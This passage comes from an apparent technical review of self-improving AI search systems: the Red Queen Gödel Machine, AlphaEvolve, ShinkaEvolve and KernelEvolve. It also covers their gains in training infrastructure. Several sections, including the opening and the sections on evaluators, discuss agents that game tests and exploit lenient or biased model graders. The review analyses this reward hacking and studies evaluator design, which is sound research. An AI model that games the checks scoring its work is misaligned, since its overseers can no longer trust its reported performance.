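A search that pools results over clades would heavily reward this kind of lineage. Children inherit their parent's code, so most would inherit the trick, and each pass would count for the variant that introduced the trick and for all its ancestors. If that variant and two children each pass all ten tests, their clade has 30 passes in 30, and its Beta distribution has a mean of 97%. A clade without the trick that has 19 passes in 30 would almost never get the higher draw, so nearly every expansion would go to the lineage that games the test.

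The HGM's safeguards don't help here because they protect against luck. More tests lower the score of a variant that was merely lucky, but a trick that works every time looks better the more it is tested. The first percentile, which the HGM uses to pick its final agent, rises from 66% after ten passes in ten tests to 89% after forty in forty.

A test can also stop being useful even when no agent games it. In one search for agents that write scientific papers, a fixed reviewer eventually accepted all 75 validation papers, so its decisions could no longer distinguish good agents from better ones.

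### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

The run with the fixed reviewer was a control experiment in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), which proposes improving the evaluator during the search. The researchers, most of them at the University of Cambridge, released the system (RQGM) in June 2026 and revised the paper in October. The name comes from a biological hypothesis that species must keep adapting just to survive, because the species around them adapt too.

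Each variant in the RQGM's archive is a shared codebase with agents for several roles, such as a paper writer and a reviewer that accepts or rejects its papers. As in Hyperagents, a meta agent can edit all of this code, including its own. Only the code that runs the search and records the scores is out of its reach. The search proceeds as follows:

1. Freeze a copy of the current evaluator. It grades the work of every variant until the next checkpoint, and this period is an epoch.
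2. During the epoch, expand and test variants as the HGM does. When testing a variant, pick the role with the fewest tests so far, so that writers and reviewers get equal attention.
3. At the checkpoint, compare the frozen evaluator with challengers from the archive on a fixed set of labelled examples, the anchor. The one with the highest cautious estimate of its accuracy takes over, and the current evaluator wins ties.
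4. If the evaluator has changed, erase every record that depended on the old one, recompute the counts for all variants and clades, and start the next epoch.

The anchor for paper reviewers is a set of real conference decisions, and the anchor for proof graders is a set of human marks on solutions to Olympiad problems. Code reviewers in the Polyglot run had to predict whether a project had accepted or rejected a proposed change. The meta agent sees results only on training examples, while a separate validation set guides the search, which makes it harder to gain by memorizing answers.

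The cautious estimate is the fifth percentile of a Beta distribution, similar to the HGM's rule for choosing the final agent. Iacob and colleagues describe a promoted challenger as statistically better than the evaluator it replaces, but the rule does not test the difference between them. As in the HGM, a candidate with more evidence can win despite a lower observed accuracy, so the new evaluator can be worse than the previous one.

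### Why the old records have to go

Suppose a lenient reviewer has accepted 16 of 20 papers from an older variant. A stricter reviewer, who would accept 40% of the older variant's papers, then takes over and accepts 10 of 20 from a new variant. If the search keeps all the records, the older variant leads by 80% to 50%, although the new one is better by the current standard. The older variant would need 60 more tests before its pooled rate fell to 50%.

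The clade counts would spread this error to the older variant's ancestors. A clade's pass rate would then depend partly on how many of its tests ran before the change, so old lineages would look promising because of their age. Scaling down the old scores would not fix this, because two reviewers may disagree about which variant is better as well as about how many papers to accept.

Each record lists the evaluators that influenced it, so when an evaluator changes, the RQGM erases only the records that evaluator influenced. A coding agent's results on executable tests, for example, are kept when the code reviewer changes. The RQGM retests variants with erased records only when the search returns to them, and it can reuse their saved papers or proofs.

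Only one standard is in force at a time, so Iacob and colleagues can apply the HGM's theorem to each epoch separately. But the theorem still assumes exact knowledge of CMP, so it guarantees little about a real search.

The researchers tested erasure by switching it off in a run on paper reviewing with a weaker model, Nemotron 3 Super. They compared the ranking of variants before and after each replacement of the reviewer. Without erasure, the rank correlation stayed at 0.90 or higher, where 1 means an unchanged order, so a new reviewer had little influence on the search. One displaced reviewer regained its place, and eventually the replacements stopped. In the runs with erasure, the correlation settled well below 1, and the best lineage still survived.

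Part of that drop would occur even if the new reviewer were the same as the old one, because the search would rank variants using a fresh set of noisy tests. The control also cannot show that erasure produces better writers, because each run's writer faced a different reviewer. The argument for erasure therefore rests mainly on the logic of the estimate, which is strong.

### The cost of starting again

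A checkpoint after c evaluations can make at most c records obsolete. If the evaluator could change after every evaluation, the worst-case number of repeated scores would be 1 + 2 + … + B, or about B²/2, where B is the evaluation budget. For the main runs, which had a budget of 12,288 evaluations, that is about 75 million.

The RQGM instead places its checkpoints at powers of two (after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on). Each checkpoint is one larger than the sum of all earlier ones, so the total stays below 2B. For the main runs, the checkpoints up to 8,192 total at most 16,383 records.

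The widening gaps also give later evaluators more time to guide the search. In a run of 12,288 evaluations, the last evaluator takes over no later than evaluation 8,192 and guides at least the final third of the run. This helps if evaluators keep getting better, but the search cannot correct a bad late choice of evaluator.

### Results against fixed evaluators

The baseline, HGM-H, combines the editable agents of Hyperagents with the HGM's search and keeps its evaluators fixed. Iacob and colleagues gave both methods the same number of evaluations and report one search per method in each domain. The backbone model was GPT-6 Astra for DeepSWE, a set of long software-engineering tasks, and GPT-5.5 for the other domains.

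| | HGM-H | Best RQGM agent | Size of the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% | 28 tasks |
| Polyglot, tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% | 166 tasks |
| Paper writing, mean acceptance | 21.8% | 40.5% | 100 papers, 4 model reviewers |
| Proof writing, mean mark out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 | 20 problems, 3 model graders |

The seven-point lead on DeepSWE comes from solving 23 tasks against 21, and the difference has a standard error of about 11 points. There is also little reason to credit the changing evaluator for the lead. The RQGM had replaced its code reviewer three times before it created the winning coder, but those three reviewers accepted between 93% and 100% of the patches that failed the tests, so their verdicts could hardly have helped distinguish good coders from bad ones.

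The last DeepSWE reviewer was more discriminating, accepting 21% of failing patches but only 35% of passing ones. The run replaced its reviewer 11 times but used only seven reviewers besides the original, so at least four of the replacements reinstated a reviewer it had already replaced. This could not happen with exact accuracy scores, because each new evaluator would have to score higher than the one before.

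The lead on Polyglot, 119 tasks to 116, is also well within chance. The stronger claim there is that the RQGM passed HGM-H's score with 1.35 to 1.72 times fewer tokens. It used fewer because a code reviewer gives its verdict in a single call, while a coding test requires a long series of actions. About 90% of the accepted edits changed code that the coder and reviewer shared, so improving both roles did not require twice as many edits.

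Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) suggest in *who evaluates the evaluator* that the reviewer detects aspects of code quality that tests miss, such as maintainability. This may be true, but the final comparison measured only whether the code passed its tests.

### Writing papers and proofs

The lead in paper writing is much larger. The next table shows how often each of the four reviewers accepted papers by the two writers, and how each reviewer judged 100 human papers with known conference decisions.

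| Reviewer | Agreement with conference decisions | Human papers accepted | HGM-H writer's papers accepted | Best RQGM writer's papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana AI's fixed prompt | 63% | 13% | 1% | 5% |
| Published Hyperagents reviewer | 73% | 25% | 12% | 40% |
| HGM-H reviewer | 88% | 45% | 64% | 86% |
| RQGM reviewer | 80% | 32% | 10% | 31% |

All four reviewers preferred the RQGM writer, and three of the differences are too large to be explained by chance in the sample of papers. Leaving out the RQGM's own reviewer changes little, as the RQGM writer's average acceptance is then 44% against 26%. An RQGM writer from much earlier in the search, found using almost the same number of tokens as the HGM-H writer, averaged 38.8% acceptance across all four reviewers.

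The comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the evaluator, though. HGM-H's writer learned from Sakana AI's prompt, the least accurate reviewer in the table and by far the harshest. If nearly every paper fails, the search has almost no information about which writer is better. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that this reviewer provided a weak signal. A fixed but more accurate reviewer, such as HGM-H's own, might have produced a much better writer, but the main experiments do not test this.

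The gains in proof writing are less certain. When the RQGM's token use was closest to HGM-H's, their provers had the same mean mark, 3.73. The RQGM found a better prover only after 88.0 million search tokens. HGM-H found its best prover after 21.5 million and did not improve on it within the same evaluation budget.

A human-designed proof-writing pipeline, which had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, scored 4.07 and earned full marks 55.0% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the RQGM's best prover. Each prover wrote only 20 proofs, and each mean mark has a standard error of at least 0.4, so the ranking could easily change with other problems.

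The RQGM's own grader also scored its prover more generously than the other two graders did, giving full marks to 60% of its proofs, compared with 40% and 45%. Without that grader, the RQGM's mean falls to 4.03, slightly below the human-designed pipeline's 4.08 but still above HGM-H's 3.60. A prover optimized over a long search to score well with one grader may learn what that grader rewards, even if the grader changes during the search.

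The RQGM found a grader that agreed with the human marks more often than any grader from HGM-H, and did so with a third of the search tokens.

### Correcting a reviewer that favoured machine-written papers

HGM-H's reviewer agreed with the conference decisions most often, but it accepted machine-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. The conference data contains only human papers, so testing on it could not detect this bias. A writer trained against such a reviewer could get its papers accepted without improving them.

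The RQGM can change its objective at a checkpoint, and Iacob and colleagues used this to counter the bias. After a replacement, they collect the machine-written papers that the old reviewer had accepted. Later reviewers earn credit for rejecting these papers as well as for matching the conference decisions:

score = ½ × share of good human papers accepted + ¼ × share of weak human papers rejected + ¼ × share of collected machine papers rejected

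Here, good papers are those the conference accepted, and weak papers are those it rejected. A reviewer that accepts every paper or rejects every paper scores only 0.5. A reviewer that accepts 80% of the good papers and rejects 80% of the weak ones scores 0.65 if it rejects 20% of the machine papers, and 0.80 if it rejects 80% of them.

The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 31% of those by the best RQGM writer. It was less accurate, however, agreeing with 80% of the conference decisions, compared with 88% for HGM-H's reviewer and 84% for the RQGM's reviewers before the correction. It accepted only 10% of the HGM-H writer's papers, so the near-equal rates apply to the best RQGM writer and not to machine-written papers in general.

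Equal rates would be the right target only if the machine-written papers were as good as the human ones, but no human expert judged them. The score treats every collected machine paper as deserving rejection. This is a reasonable way to counter a known bias, but it would lower the score of any reviewer that recognized a good machine-written paper.

### The labels as a ceiling

*The Red Queen hypothesis* (Alex Iacob, University of Cambridge, 2026) describes an evaluation that gets harder as the agent improves. But the evaluators that the search promoted did not always become harder to satisfy. The largest single improvement in the proof grader came from an edit that told it to stop marking down short but sound proofs. The Polyglot code reviewers progressively narrowed their grounds for rejection. Evaluators come to agree more closely with the labels, whether that makes them stricter or more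 lenient.

This protects the search from drifting toward a standard that no person would accept, but limits how far the evaluator can improve. If the anchor has 100 equally weighted labels and the accuracy scores are exact, each replacement must get at least one more label right than the evaluator it replaces, so there can be at most 100 replacements. An evaluator that matched every conference decision would also reproduce their mistakes. Iacob and colleagues hope to add further objectives to the anchor, as they did for machine-written papers, and keep the labels only as a guardrail. Each added objective would then need its own justification, because the labels could not be used to judge whether it was a good one.

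The labelled examples also differ from the work that the evaluator has to judge during the search. On DeepSWE, the current reviewer's score on the labelled examples rose from 0.03 to 0.22 over the first three replacements, but the new reviewers still approved almost every failing patch from the search. Similarly, the biased paper reviewer was accurate on human-written papers but judged machine-written ones poorly.

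For papers, the gap is especially hard to close. The writer starts as a single model call that receives a title and an abstract and has no tools for running experiments. The edits in the best writer's lineage added no such tools and mostly improved its instructions, its formatting and the length of its papers. A reviewer's acceptance therefore measures how convincing a paper is, and a convincing paper without real experiments has no scientific value. The experiment does show that a search can produce a writer whose papers satisfy several model reviewers, including three that had no part in guiding the search.

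Longer searches may help, but they use many more tokens. The search that found the best paper writer used 221.8 million tokens, five times as many as the search for the RQGM's earlier writer, and raised mean acceptance only from 38.8% to 40.5%. Validation tests used 65% to 69% of the tokens in the three main GPT-5.5 runs. Iacob and colleagues cut the cost of a search for paper reviewers about thirteenfold, with similar accuracy, by using GPT-5.5 only for the edits and the cheaper Nemotron 3 Ultra for the reviews. They have not yet tried this on coding or proofs, where a cheaper model might make more mistakes.

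## How AlphaEvolve searches for programs

The Red Queen Gödel Machine uses language models as graders because no simple test can score a scientific paper. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind released in May 2025, mostly avoids this difficulty by focusing on problems whose answers ordinary code can score. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a person defines the problem and the score, and language models repeatedly rewrite a program to raise that score. The program may be the solution itself, such as a rule for scheduling jobs, or it may search for the solution, such as a dense packing of circles.

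AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines and used millions of model samples. AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines in any language and needs only thousands of samples. It can therefore spend hours testing a candidate, while in FunSearch each test had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor.

### What the user supplies

The user starts with a program and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The rest is a fixed skeleton that connects those parts to a scoring function. The scoring function runs the program and returns one or more numbers, which AlphaEvolve tries to maximize. If the user wants faster code, the function can return the negative of the running time. The first version of the program has to run but can be crude, with functions that only return constants.

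A good scoring function also rewards partial progress. In the search for faster ways to multiply matrices, each candidate was an algorithm for finding procedures with few multiplications. The evaluator ran it from many random starting points and scored both the fewest multiplications it found and the share of runs that reached that number. If two candidates find a procedure with 49 multiplications, one in 2% of its runs and the other in 20%, the second scores higher, although neither has set a record. The evaluator also rounded the numbers in each procedure to whole or half values to make sure the procedure was exact.

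AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, using an algorithm from 1969. Across more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

### One candidate's path through the loop

Novikov and colleagues illustrate the loop with a program that trains an image classifier:

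1. The database supplies a parent and an earlier program as inspiration. The parent is a neural network with three residual blocks, a common building unit in image models, and it classifies 86.2% of images correctly. The earlier program is a plainer network that scores 79.6%.
2. The prompt sampler combines both programs and their scores with instructions and any background material from the user, such as equations or papers.
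3. A language model proposes six blocks instead of three and an optimizer that discourages large weights. For each change, it writes out the exact code to find and the code to put in its place.
4. AlphaEvolve applies these changes to the parent's code, which produces the child.
5. The evaluator runs the child and returns its scores.
6. The database stores the child, which can then appear in later prompts as a parent or an inspiration.

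The evaluator can test a child in stages and drop it as soon as it does badly. Suppose full training takes ten hours, a trial run takes 15 minutes, and one child in five does well enough in the trial to continue. Testing 100 children then takes 225 hours instead of 1,000. However, the trial may reject a child that would have done well after full training. This could happen to the six-block network, since larger networks often need longer training before they show an advantage.

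The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce candidates quickly and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro, which occasionally contributed better ones. AlphaEvolve works on many candidates at once, but this doesn't speed up a single line of descent. The matrix-multiplication program that Novikov and colleagues print took 15 mutations to develop. If each mutation built on the last and took an hour to test, developing the program would take at least 15 hours, however many machines were available.

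### Evolving a program and evolving an agent

AlphaEvolve does not edit the code that runs its search. When it finds a better image classifier, its models, prompt sampler and database stay the same, so the next search is no better than the last. In the DGM, an agent that gets better at editing files can use that skill when it next edits its own code.

In AlphaEvolve's kind of search, the evolved program does not write its successors, even when it is an agent. *ShinkaEvolve* presents an open system that works much like AlphaEvolve, and one of its experiments evolved a scaffold for competition mathematics that could make at most ten model calls per problem. The best scaffold used seven calls, of which three solved the problem independently, three reviewed the solutions, and one combined them. It did better than a single call or a majority vote, but it was not used to write the next scaffold.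 Sakana AI lists both the DGM and ShinkaEvolve among its work on recursive self-improvement, although only the DGM's agents edit themselves.

Lineage potential is also narrower in AlphaEvolve than in the DGM. As in Organon, the program does none of the editing, so its lineage potential depends only on how easily it can be improved.

A result can still improve later searches indirectly. AlphaEvolve has sped up training of the Gemini models it runs on, but Novikov and colleagues say this feedback loop takes months. The search also benefits from new models whose improvements come mostly or entirely from other work. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the default model in the cloud version changed from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash in June 2026, to 3.8 Flash in September and to a Gemini 4 model in October.

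### Prompt evolution and the ablations

AlphaEvolve has an optional step that comes closer to self-improvement. A language model suggests instructions and context for the prompts, and AlphaEvolve evolves these suggestions in a separate database, alongside the programs. A suggestion's score presumably depends on the programs that the models write with its help. The search can thus improve the instructions for its own edits, but the code that selects parents and builds prompts stays fixed.

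Novikov and colleagues tested this step and four other components by removing them one at a time. They used two problems, matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping.

| Component removed | What the search did instead | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gave the models the initial program every time | Both |
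| Context | Left information about the problem out of the prompt | Both |
| Prompt evolution | Did without the evolved instructions | Matrix multiplication |
| Full-file evolution | Evolved only the loss function, which measures a solution's error | Matrix multiplication |
| Larger model | Used a single small model | Matrix multiplication |

The AlphaEvolve paper reports that every component made a significant difference, based on three runs of each version. The evidence for prompt evolution comes from one problem, and the improved prompts might not help with another.

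The version without evolution shows that building on earlier programs works better than starting over each time, but not which earlier programs to build on. Novikov and colleagues do not report a version that always edits the best program, which would have tested this, as the greedy version of the DGM did.

### How the database chooses parents

The 2025 paper describes the database's algorithm only as inspired by MAP-Elites and island models, two established ways of keeping a population diverse. It does not give the rule for choosing parents.

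MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by chosen features and keeps the best program in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples. If length is the feature, a 50-line program that scores 0.60 can stay in the database even though a 300-line program scores 0.65, because they belong to different cells. Another 300-line program that scores 0.64 would be dropped. An island model divides the population into groups that evolve separately and exchange programs only occasionally, so one early success cannot take over the whole search.

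In all later descriptions, the choice of parent depends on current scores. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) states that the generator takes "some of the better-performing programs". According to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025), new code becomes the parent for the next generation if it performs better. The API reference mentions "standard fitness-based selection" and one alternative for problems with several metrics, in which the search picks a parent from the Pareto frontier with a probability that the user sets. The Pareto frontier is the set of programs that no other program beats on one metric without losing on another.

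For example, suppose program A is 95% accurate and takes 42 milliseconds, B is 93% accurate and takes 30, and C is 92% accurate and takes 45. A and B are both on the frontier because A is more accurate and B is faster. C is not, because A and B are both faster and more accurate than it is. Novikov and colleagues found that using several metrics often improved results even when only one of them mattered, perhaps because the prompts then contained a wider variety of good programs.

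None of these rules estimates how well a program's descendants will perform. Keeping a weak but unusual program gives it a chance to have good descendants, but doesn't involve predicting whether it will. The cloud version records each program's parents, so it has the data for a clade estimate like the HGM's, but no setting in the API reference uses descendants' scores.

The settings also refer to reseeding islands, which usually means refilling a weak island with copies from a stronger one. If all the copies come from one program, the island contains only that program's descendants, so comparing islands is a little like comparing clades. But reseeding decides which groups survive. Google has not published how AlphaEvolve reseeds islands.

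Scores can be an especially poor guide to a program's quality in one of the setups that Novikov and colleagues used for mathematics. Each candidate was a search heuristic that had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. Early heuristics were good at making large gains from a poor start, and later ones were good at fine adjustments. If the score is simply the quality of the final construction, it depends on when a heuristic ran as well as on how good it is, so a late heuristic that changes nothing will beat an early one that made a huge improvement.

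Google's advice to users takes potential into account only for the first program. The API reference recommends against starting with a highly optimized program, because it leaves little room to improve. It also tells users to tidy their code before the search, with clear names and short explanations, and warns that "Spaghetti code == Noisy search space". Tidying a program doesn't raise its score, so this advice makes sense only if two programs with equal scores can differ in how well their descendants will do. A rule based on scores cannot distinguish such programs during the search. AlphaEvolve lets users add a model's rating of a program's simplicity as another metric, which might help, but Google has published no test of this.

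### Published selection rules in open systems

ShinkaEvolve publishes its rules for choosing parents. It first picks an island at random and then a parent within it. One rule ranks the programs by score and gives the program at rank r a weight of

r^(−α)

If α is 0, every program has the same chance, and as α grows, the search comes closer to always editing the best one. The other rule adapts the DGM's formula:

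w = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(F − F₀))) × 1 / (1 + n)

F is the program's score, F₀ is the median score on the island, n is the program's number of children, and λ sets how strongly the rule favours high scores. The DGM instead fixes F₀ at 0.5, which works when the score is the share of tasks solved but not for most other scores. In ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing task, the score is the sum of the radii of 26 circles packed into a unit square, and good programs all score around 2.6. With F₀ at 0.5, they would all have nearly the same weight.

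The table shows the chance of selection for three programs, with α = 1 and, as an illustration, λ = 100.

| Score | Rank rule | Adapted DGM rule, no children yet | Adapted DGM rule, best program has three children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.63 | 55% | 54% | 23% |
| 2.62 | 27% | 37% | 62% |
| 2.60 | 18% | 9% | 15% |

As in the DGM, the number of children matters but their scores do not.

In the circle-packing comparison of selection rules, always editing the best program worked well at first but soon stopped producing gains. The adapted DGM rule kept producing gains and performed best overall.

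Variety, which a greedy search lacks, seems to matter a great deal on this task. Before testing a new program, ShinkaEvolve compares its code with that of the other programs on its island. If the similarity is above a threshold such as 0.95, ShinkaEvolve uses a language model to judge whether the program is meaningfully different, and rejects it if it isn't. Filtering by similarity alone improved results greatly compared with no filter, and adding the language model's judgement helped little. With all its components, ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing after testing only about 150 programs.

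ShinkaEvolve does measure how much children improve on their parents, but it uses this information to choose which language model writes the next edit. A model earns

e^(max(F − F_b, 0)) − 1

for each program it writes, where F_b is the score of the parent or of the initial program, whichever is higher. A failed edit earns nothing, however bad it is, and large gains count disproportionately. Before the system rescales these rewards, a model that alternates between gaining one point and losing one averages 0.86, while a model that always gains half a point averages 0.65. This suits a search that needs only one excellent program. A similar score for parents would be a simple estimate of lineage potential, but ShinkaEvolve does not include one.

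Program search can use an estimate of lineage potential, and Clade-AHD already does so for routing and packing programs. But comparisons of whole systems cannot show how much the choice of parent contributes. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another open system with islands. It beat both ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, an open system modelled on AlphaEvolve, on six of nine problems with matched budgets, but the systems differ in too many other ways to attribute this result to their selection rules.

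### AlphaEvolve as a cloud service

Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026, after a private preview. By then Google was already using it regularly, including for chip design. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system had also reduced variant-detection errors in DNA sequencing by 30%. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google runs the models, the program database and the prompt sampler, and the user supplies the evaluator. The user's computer requests a candidate program, runs it and returns the scores, along with notes such as error messages that can help the models with later edits.

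A search tests 100 programs by default and can test up to 100,000. Google Cloud's *Experimentation best practices* recommends starting with about 100 and using thousands for hard problems. If the scores show no clear trend after about 1,550 programs, the guide advises pausing to revise the problem description or the penalties. In *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) report that the retailer Coolblue improved its demand forecasts by more than 5% in 200 iterations. They also report that the payments company Klarna explored nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks and doubled the throughput of a training pipeline.

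Much of the work goes into the evaluator. InfoQ (2026) warns that the search will exploit anything the evaluator fails to measure, for example by producing fast code with errors that the tests miss. Google Cloud therefore tells users to test their evaluator on deliberately broken programs before they begin. Specifying the goal can take even longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out constraints and scores to guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

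In one case, Google DeepMind has separated AlphaEvolve's contribution from the researchers'. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the best known upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. The work of multiplying two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω. The researchers first reformulated the optimization problem, which let them adjust about 7 million parameters instead of 25,000, and designed a new optimizer for it. These changes produced about 60% of the improvement, and AlphaEvolve produced the other 40% by refining the new optimizer. Since AlphaEvolve started from the researchers' optimizer, the split does not show how far it would have got from the older method.

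## What program search has improved in AI training

The new bound on ω does not speed up matrix multiplication in practice, because the algorithms behind such bounds are faster only for matrices too large to use. But Google has also used AlphaEvolve to improve code and hardware that it runs constantly, where even a 1% improvement saves a lot of computing. Novikov and colleagues describe four such projects in their 2025 paper.

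| What AlphaEvolve changed | Compared with | Gain | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-multiplication kernel for training Gemini | A rule written by experts | 23% faster on average, 1% less training time | Yes |
| Attention kernel for running a model on GPUs | Highly optimized compiler output | 32% faster | Not reported |
| Arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU chips | A highly optimized design | Fewer bits, no figure given | Added to an upcoming chip |
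| Data-centre scheduler | The rule in use at the time | 0.7% of computing resources recovered | Yes |

Only the first comes with a measured effect on the training of a language model.

### The kernel used to train Gemini

A kernel is a small program that carries out one basic operation on an accelerator chip. To multiply two large matrices, a kernel divides them into tiles and works through the tiles in turn. If the tiles are too small, the chip spends too long moving data, and if they are too large, they don't fit in its fast memory. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices and details of the chip and compiler. Engineers can find it by testing many sizes, but they have to repeat the tests whenever the shapes change. Or they can write a general rule that picks the sizes, and AlphaEvolve improved such a rule.

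The evaluator ran each candidate rule on real TPUs, Google's own AI chips, and measured how long the kernel took. Google collected realistic matrix shapes from the kernel's users and used half to guide the search and half to test the result. A bad rule could slow the kernel but not make its results incorrect, because the rule only decides how to divide the work.

With the final rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the experts' rule, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1%. The search took days. Novikov and colleagues write that engineers used to spend several months on such work, though they said weeks in their earlier announcement.

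The two percentages together show roughly how much of the training time the kernel used. A kernel that is 23% faster needs 1/1.23, or 81%, of its former time, which is a saving of about 19%. If p is the kernel's share of training time, then

p × 0.187 = 0.01

and p is about 5.3%. This is only a rough figure because the 1% is rounded. If the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel's share was between about 3% and 8%. On a training run of 90 days, a saving of 1% is about 22 hours.

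### How far such gains can compound

A faster kernel can never save more time than it used in the first place, a limit known as Amdahl's law. If the kernel took 5.3% of training time, then after n successive speedups of 23% training takes

0.947 + 0.053 / 1.23ⁿ

of its original time. One speedup saves 1%, five save 3.4% and ten save 4.6%. Even a kernel that took no time at all would save only 5.3%.

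To reduce training time further, the search has to improve other parts of training as well. If it made every part 23% faster, training time would fall by 19%. Halving the time would take between three and four such rounds of improvement, and each round would probably be harder than the last, since the easiest speedups tend to be found first.

Gains from program search form a feedback loop only if faster training also helps the search. Otherwise, they have the same effect as if human engineers had found them. Suppose that each round of search makes training 1% faster. After ten rounds, training is 10.5% faster. If each round's gain instead grows in proportion to the speed reached so far, training is 11.0% faster after ten rounds. The feedback adds only half a percentage point, even assuming that the search never runs out of improvements and turns all the extra speed into further gains.

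Feedback would matter much more if each new model could find far larger improvements than the one before. The 2025 results come from a single pass, so they cannot show whether this happens.

### Scheduling, attention and chip design

AlphaEvolve's rule for Google's data centres decides which machine should run a waiting job. The problem is to avoid stranded resources, such as free processors on a machine that has no free memory. For each machine that could run the job, let c be the share of its free processors that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The rule gives the machine a priority of

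−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Google's scheduler favours the machine with the highest value. The last two terms penalize machines on which the job would use up one resource much faster than the other.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. Machine A has 4 processors and 16 GB free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the priority is −3. Machine B has 20 processors and 10 GB free, so c is 0.1, m is 0.8 and the priority is about −9. The rule picks A, which leaves 2 processors and 8 GB free for another job. On B, the job would have left 18 processors free but only 2 GB of memory.

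AlphaEvolve tested candidates in a simulator that replayed past workloads. The new rule beat the existing one on recent data that the search had not used, and measurements after Google introduced it confirmed the 0.7% gain. By May 2025, the rule had been in use for more than a year. This result is the best documented of the four, but it is only loosely connected to AI training. The rule covers processors and memory, not accelerators, and Google has not said how much of the recovered capacity goes to AI.

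The attention kernel is part of a model that Google runs on GPUs for users, so speeding it up makes the model cheaper to run, not to train. AlphaEvolve edited compiler-generated code that engineers rarely modify. Its edits were checked on random inputs during the search, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. AlphaEvolve also sped up the steps before and after the kernel by 15%.

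The circuit is the weakest of the four examples. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits, but the software that turns such designs into chip layouts independently made the same simplification, so the finished chip might have been no different without AlphaEvolve.

In a May 2026 update from Novikov and colleagues, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, describes a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit that went into the silicon of next-generation TPUs. Novikov and colleagues do not give the size of the gain or say whether this is the circuit from 2025, but they do give figures for other infrastructure. AlphaEvolve cut by 20% the extra writing that Google's Spanner database does when it stores data, and helped find compiler strategies that make software almost 9% smaller. It also found better rules for managing cache memory in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. The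 update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

Some customers report much larger gains in training speed. Besides Klarna's doubling, the chemistry software company Schrödinger now both trains and runs its molecular models about four times as fast. Google had probably tuned Gemini's training far more thoroughly before using AlphaEvolve, which would leave less to improve.

### Meta's KernelEvolve

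Meta runs more than a thousand ad-ranking models on NVIDIA and AMD chips and its own MTIA accelerators. Each operation needs a separate kernel for each type of chip, and an expert takes two to eight weeks to write one. *KernelEvolve* (KernelEvolve Team, Meta, 2026), first released in December 2025, describes a system that writes one in hours.

KernelEvolve searches a tree of candidate kernels. Each candidate's score is its speedup over PyTorch's compiled version, and a kernel that gives wrong results or fails to run scores zero. Documentation for the MTIA chip isn't public, so the language models that write the kernels have little information about it. The system therefore looks up the chip's constraints in a knowledge base and adds them to the prompt.

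The resulting kernels were between 1.25 and 17 times as fast as the PyTorch baselines. The smallest gain was for a step in finding candidate advertisements, and the largest was for an operation that MTIA chips perform during training. An attention operation in the language model Llama 3.1 8B became 4.6 times as fast, and a step that prepares users' histories for the ranking models became 9.8 times as fast. Meta uses the system continuously in production for hundreds of models.

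These multiples are much larger than Google's 23%, but they are for single operations and use a different baseline. By Amdahl's law, making an operation 17 times as fast saves 0.94% of the total time if the operation took 1% of it. Google saved slightly more with a much smaller speedup of a kernel that took about 5%. Meta mainly compares against code from a general-purpose compiler, whereas AlphaEvolve had to beat a rule written by specialists.

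For Meta, having a kernel at all can matter more than how fast it is. If an accelerator lacks a kernel for one data-preparation step, Meta may have to run the preparation on separate servers. For one production model, this raised the time within which 99% of requests finish from 61 to 97 milliseconds, close to the 100-millisecond limit. A correct kernel of ordinary speed would make the separate servers unnecessary.

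KernelEvolve does little to improve the models that write its kernels. Most of the gains go to models that rank advertisements, and the models that write the kernels include Claude 4.5 and GPT-5, which other companies train. Llama is a partial exception, because it can write kernels for the system and some of the new kernels make it faster. With a faster Llama, the search would need less compute, but the kernels Llama writes would not be better.

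### Architectures, data and learning algorithms

Faster kernels leave the trained model essentially unchanged. Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *ASI-Evolve*, instead searched for changes that make the model itself better. Their system retrieves ideas from a collection of human research, writes a candidate program, runs the experiment, and has a language model summarize the results for later rounds. They applied it to three parts of training separately:

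| | Baseline | Best result | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, average accuracy | DeltaNet: 51.04% | 52.01% | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
| Training data, average score | Nemotron-CC, uncleaned: 40.17 | 44.13 | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
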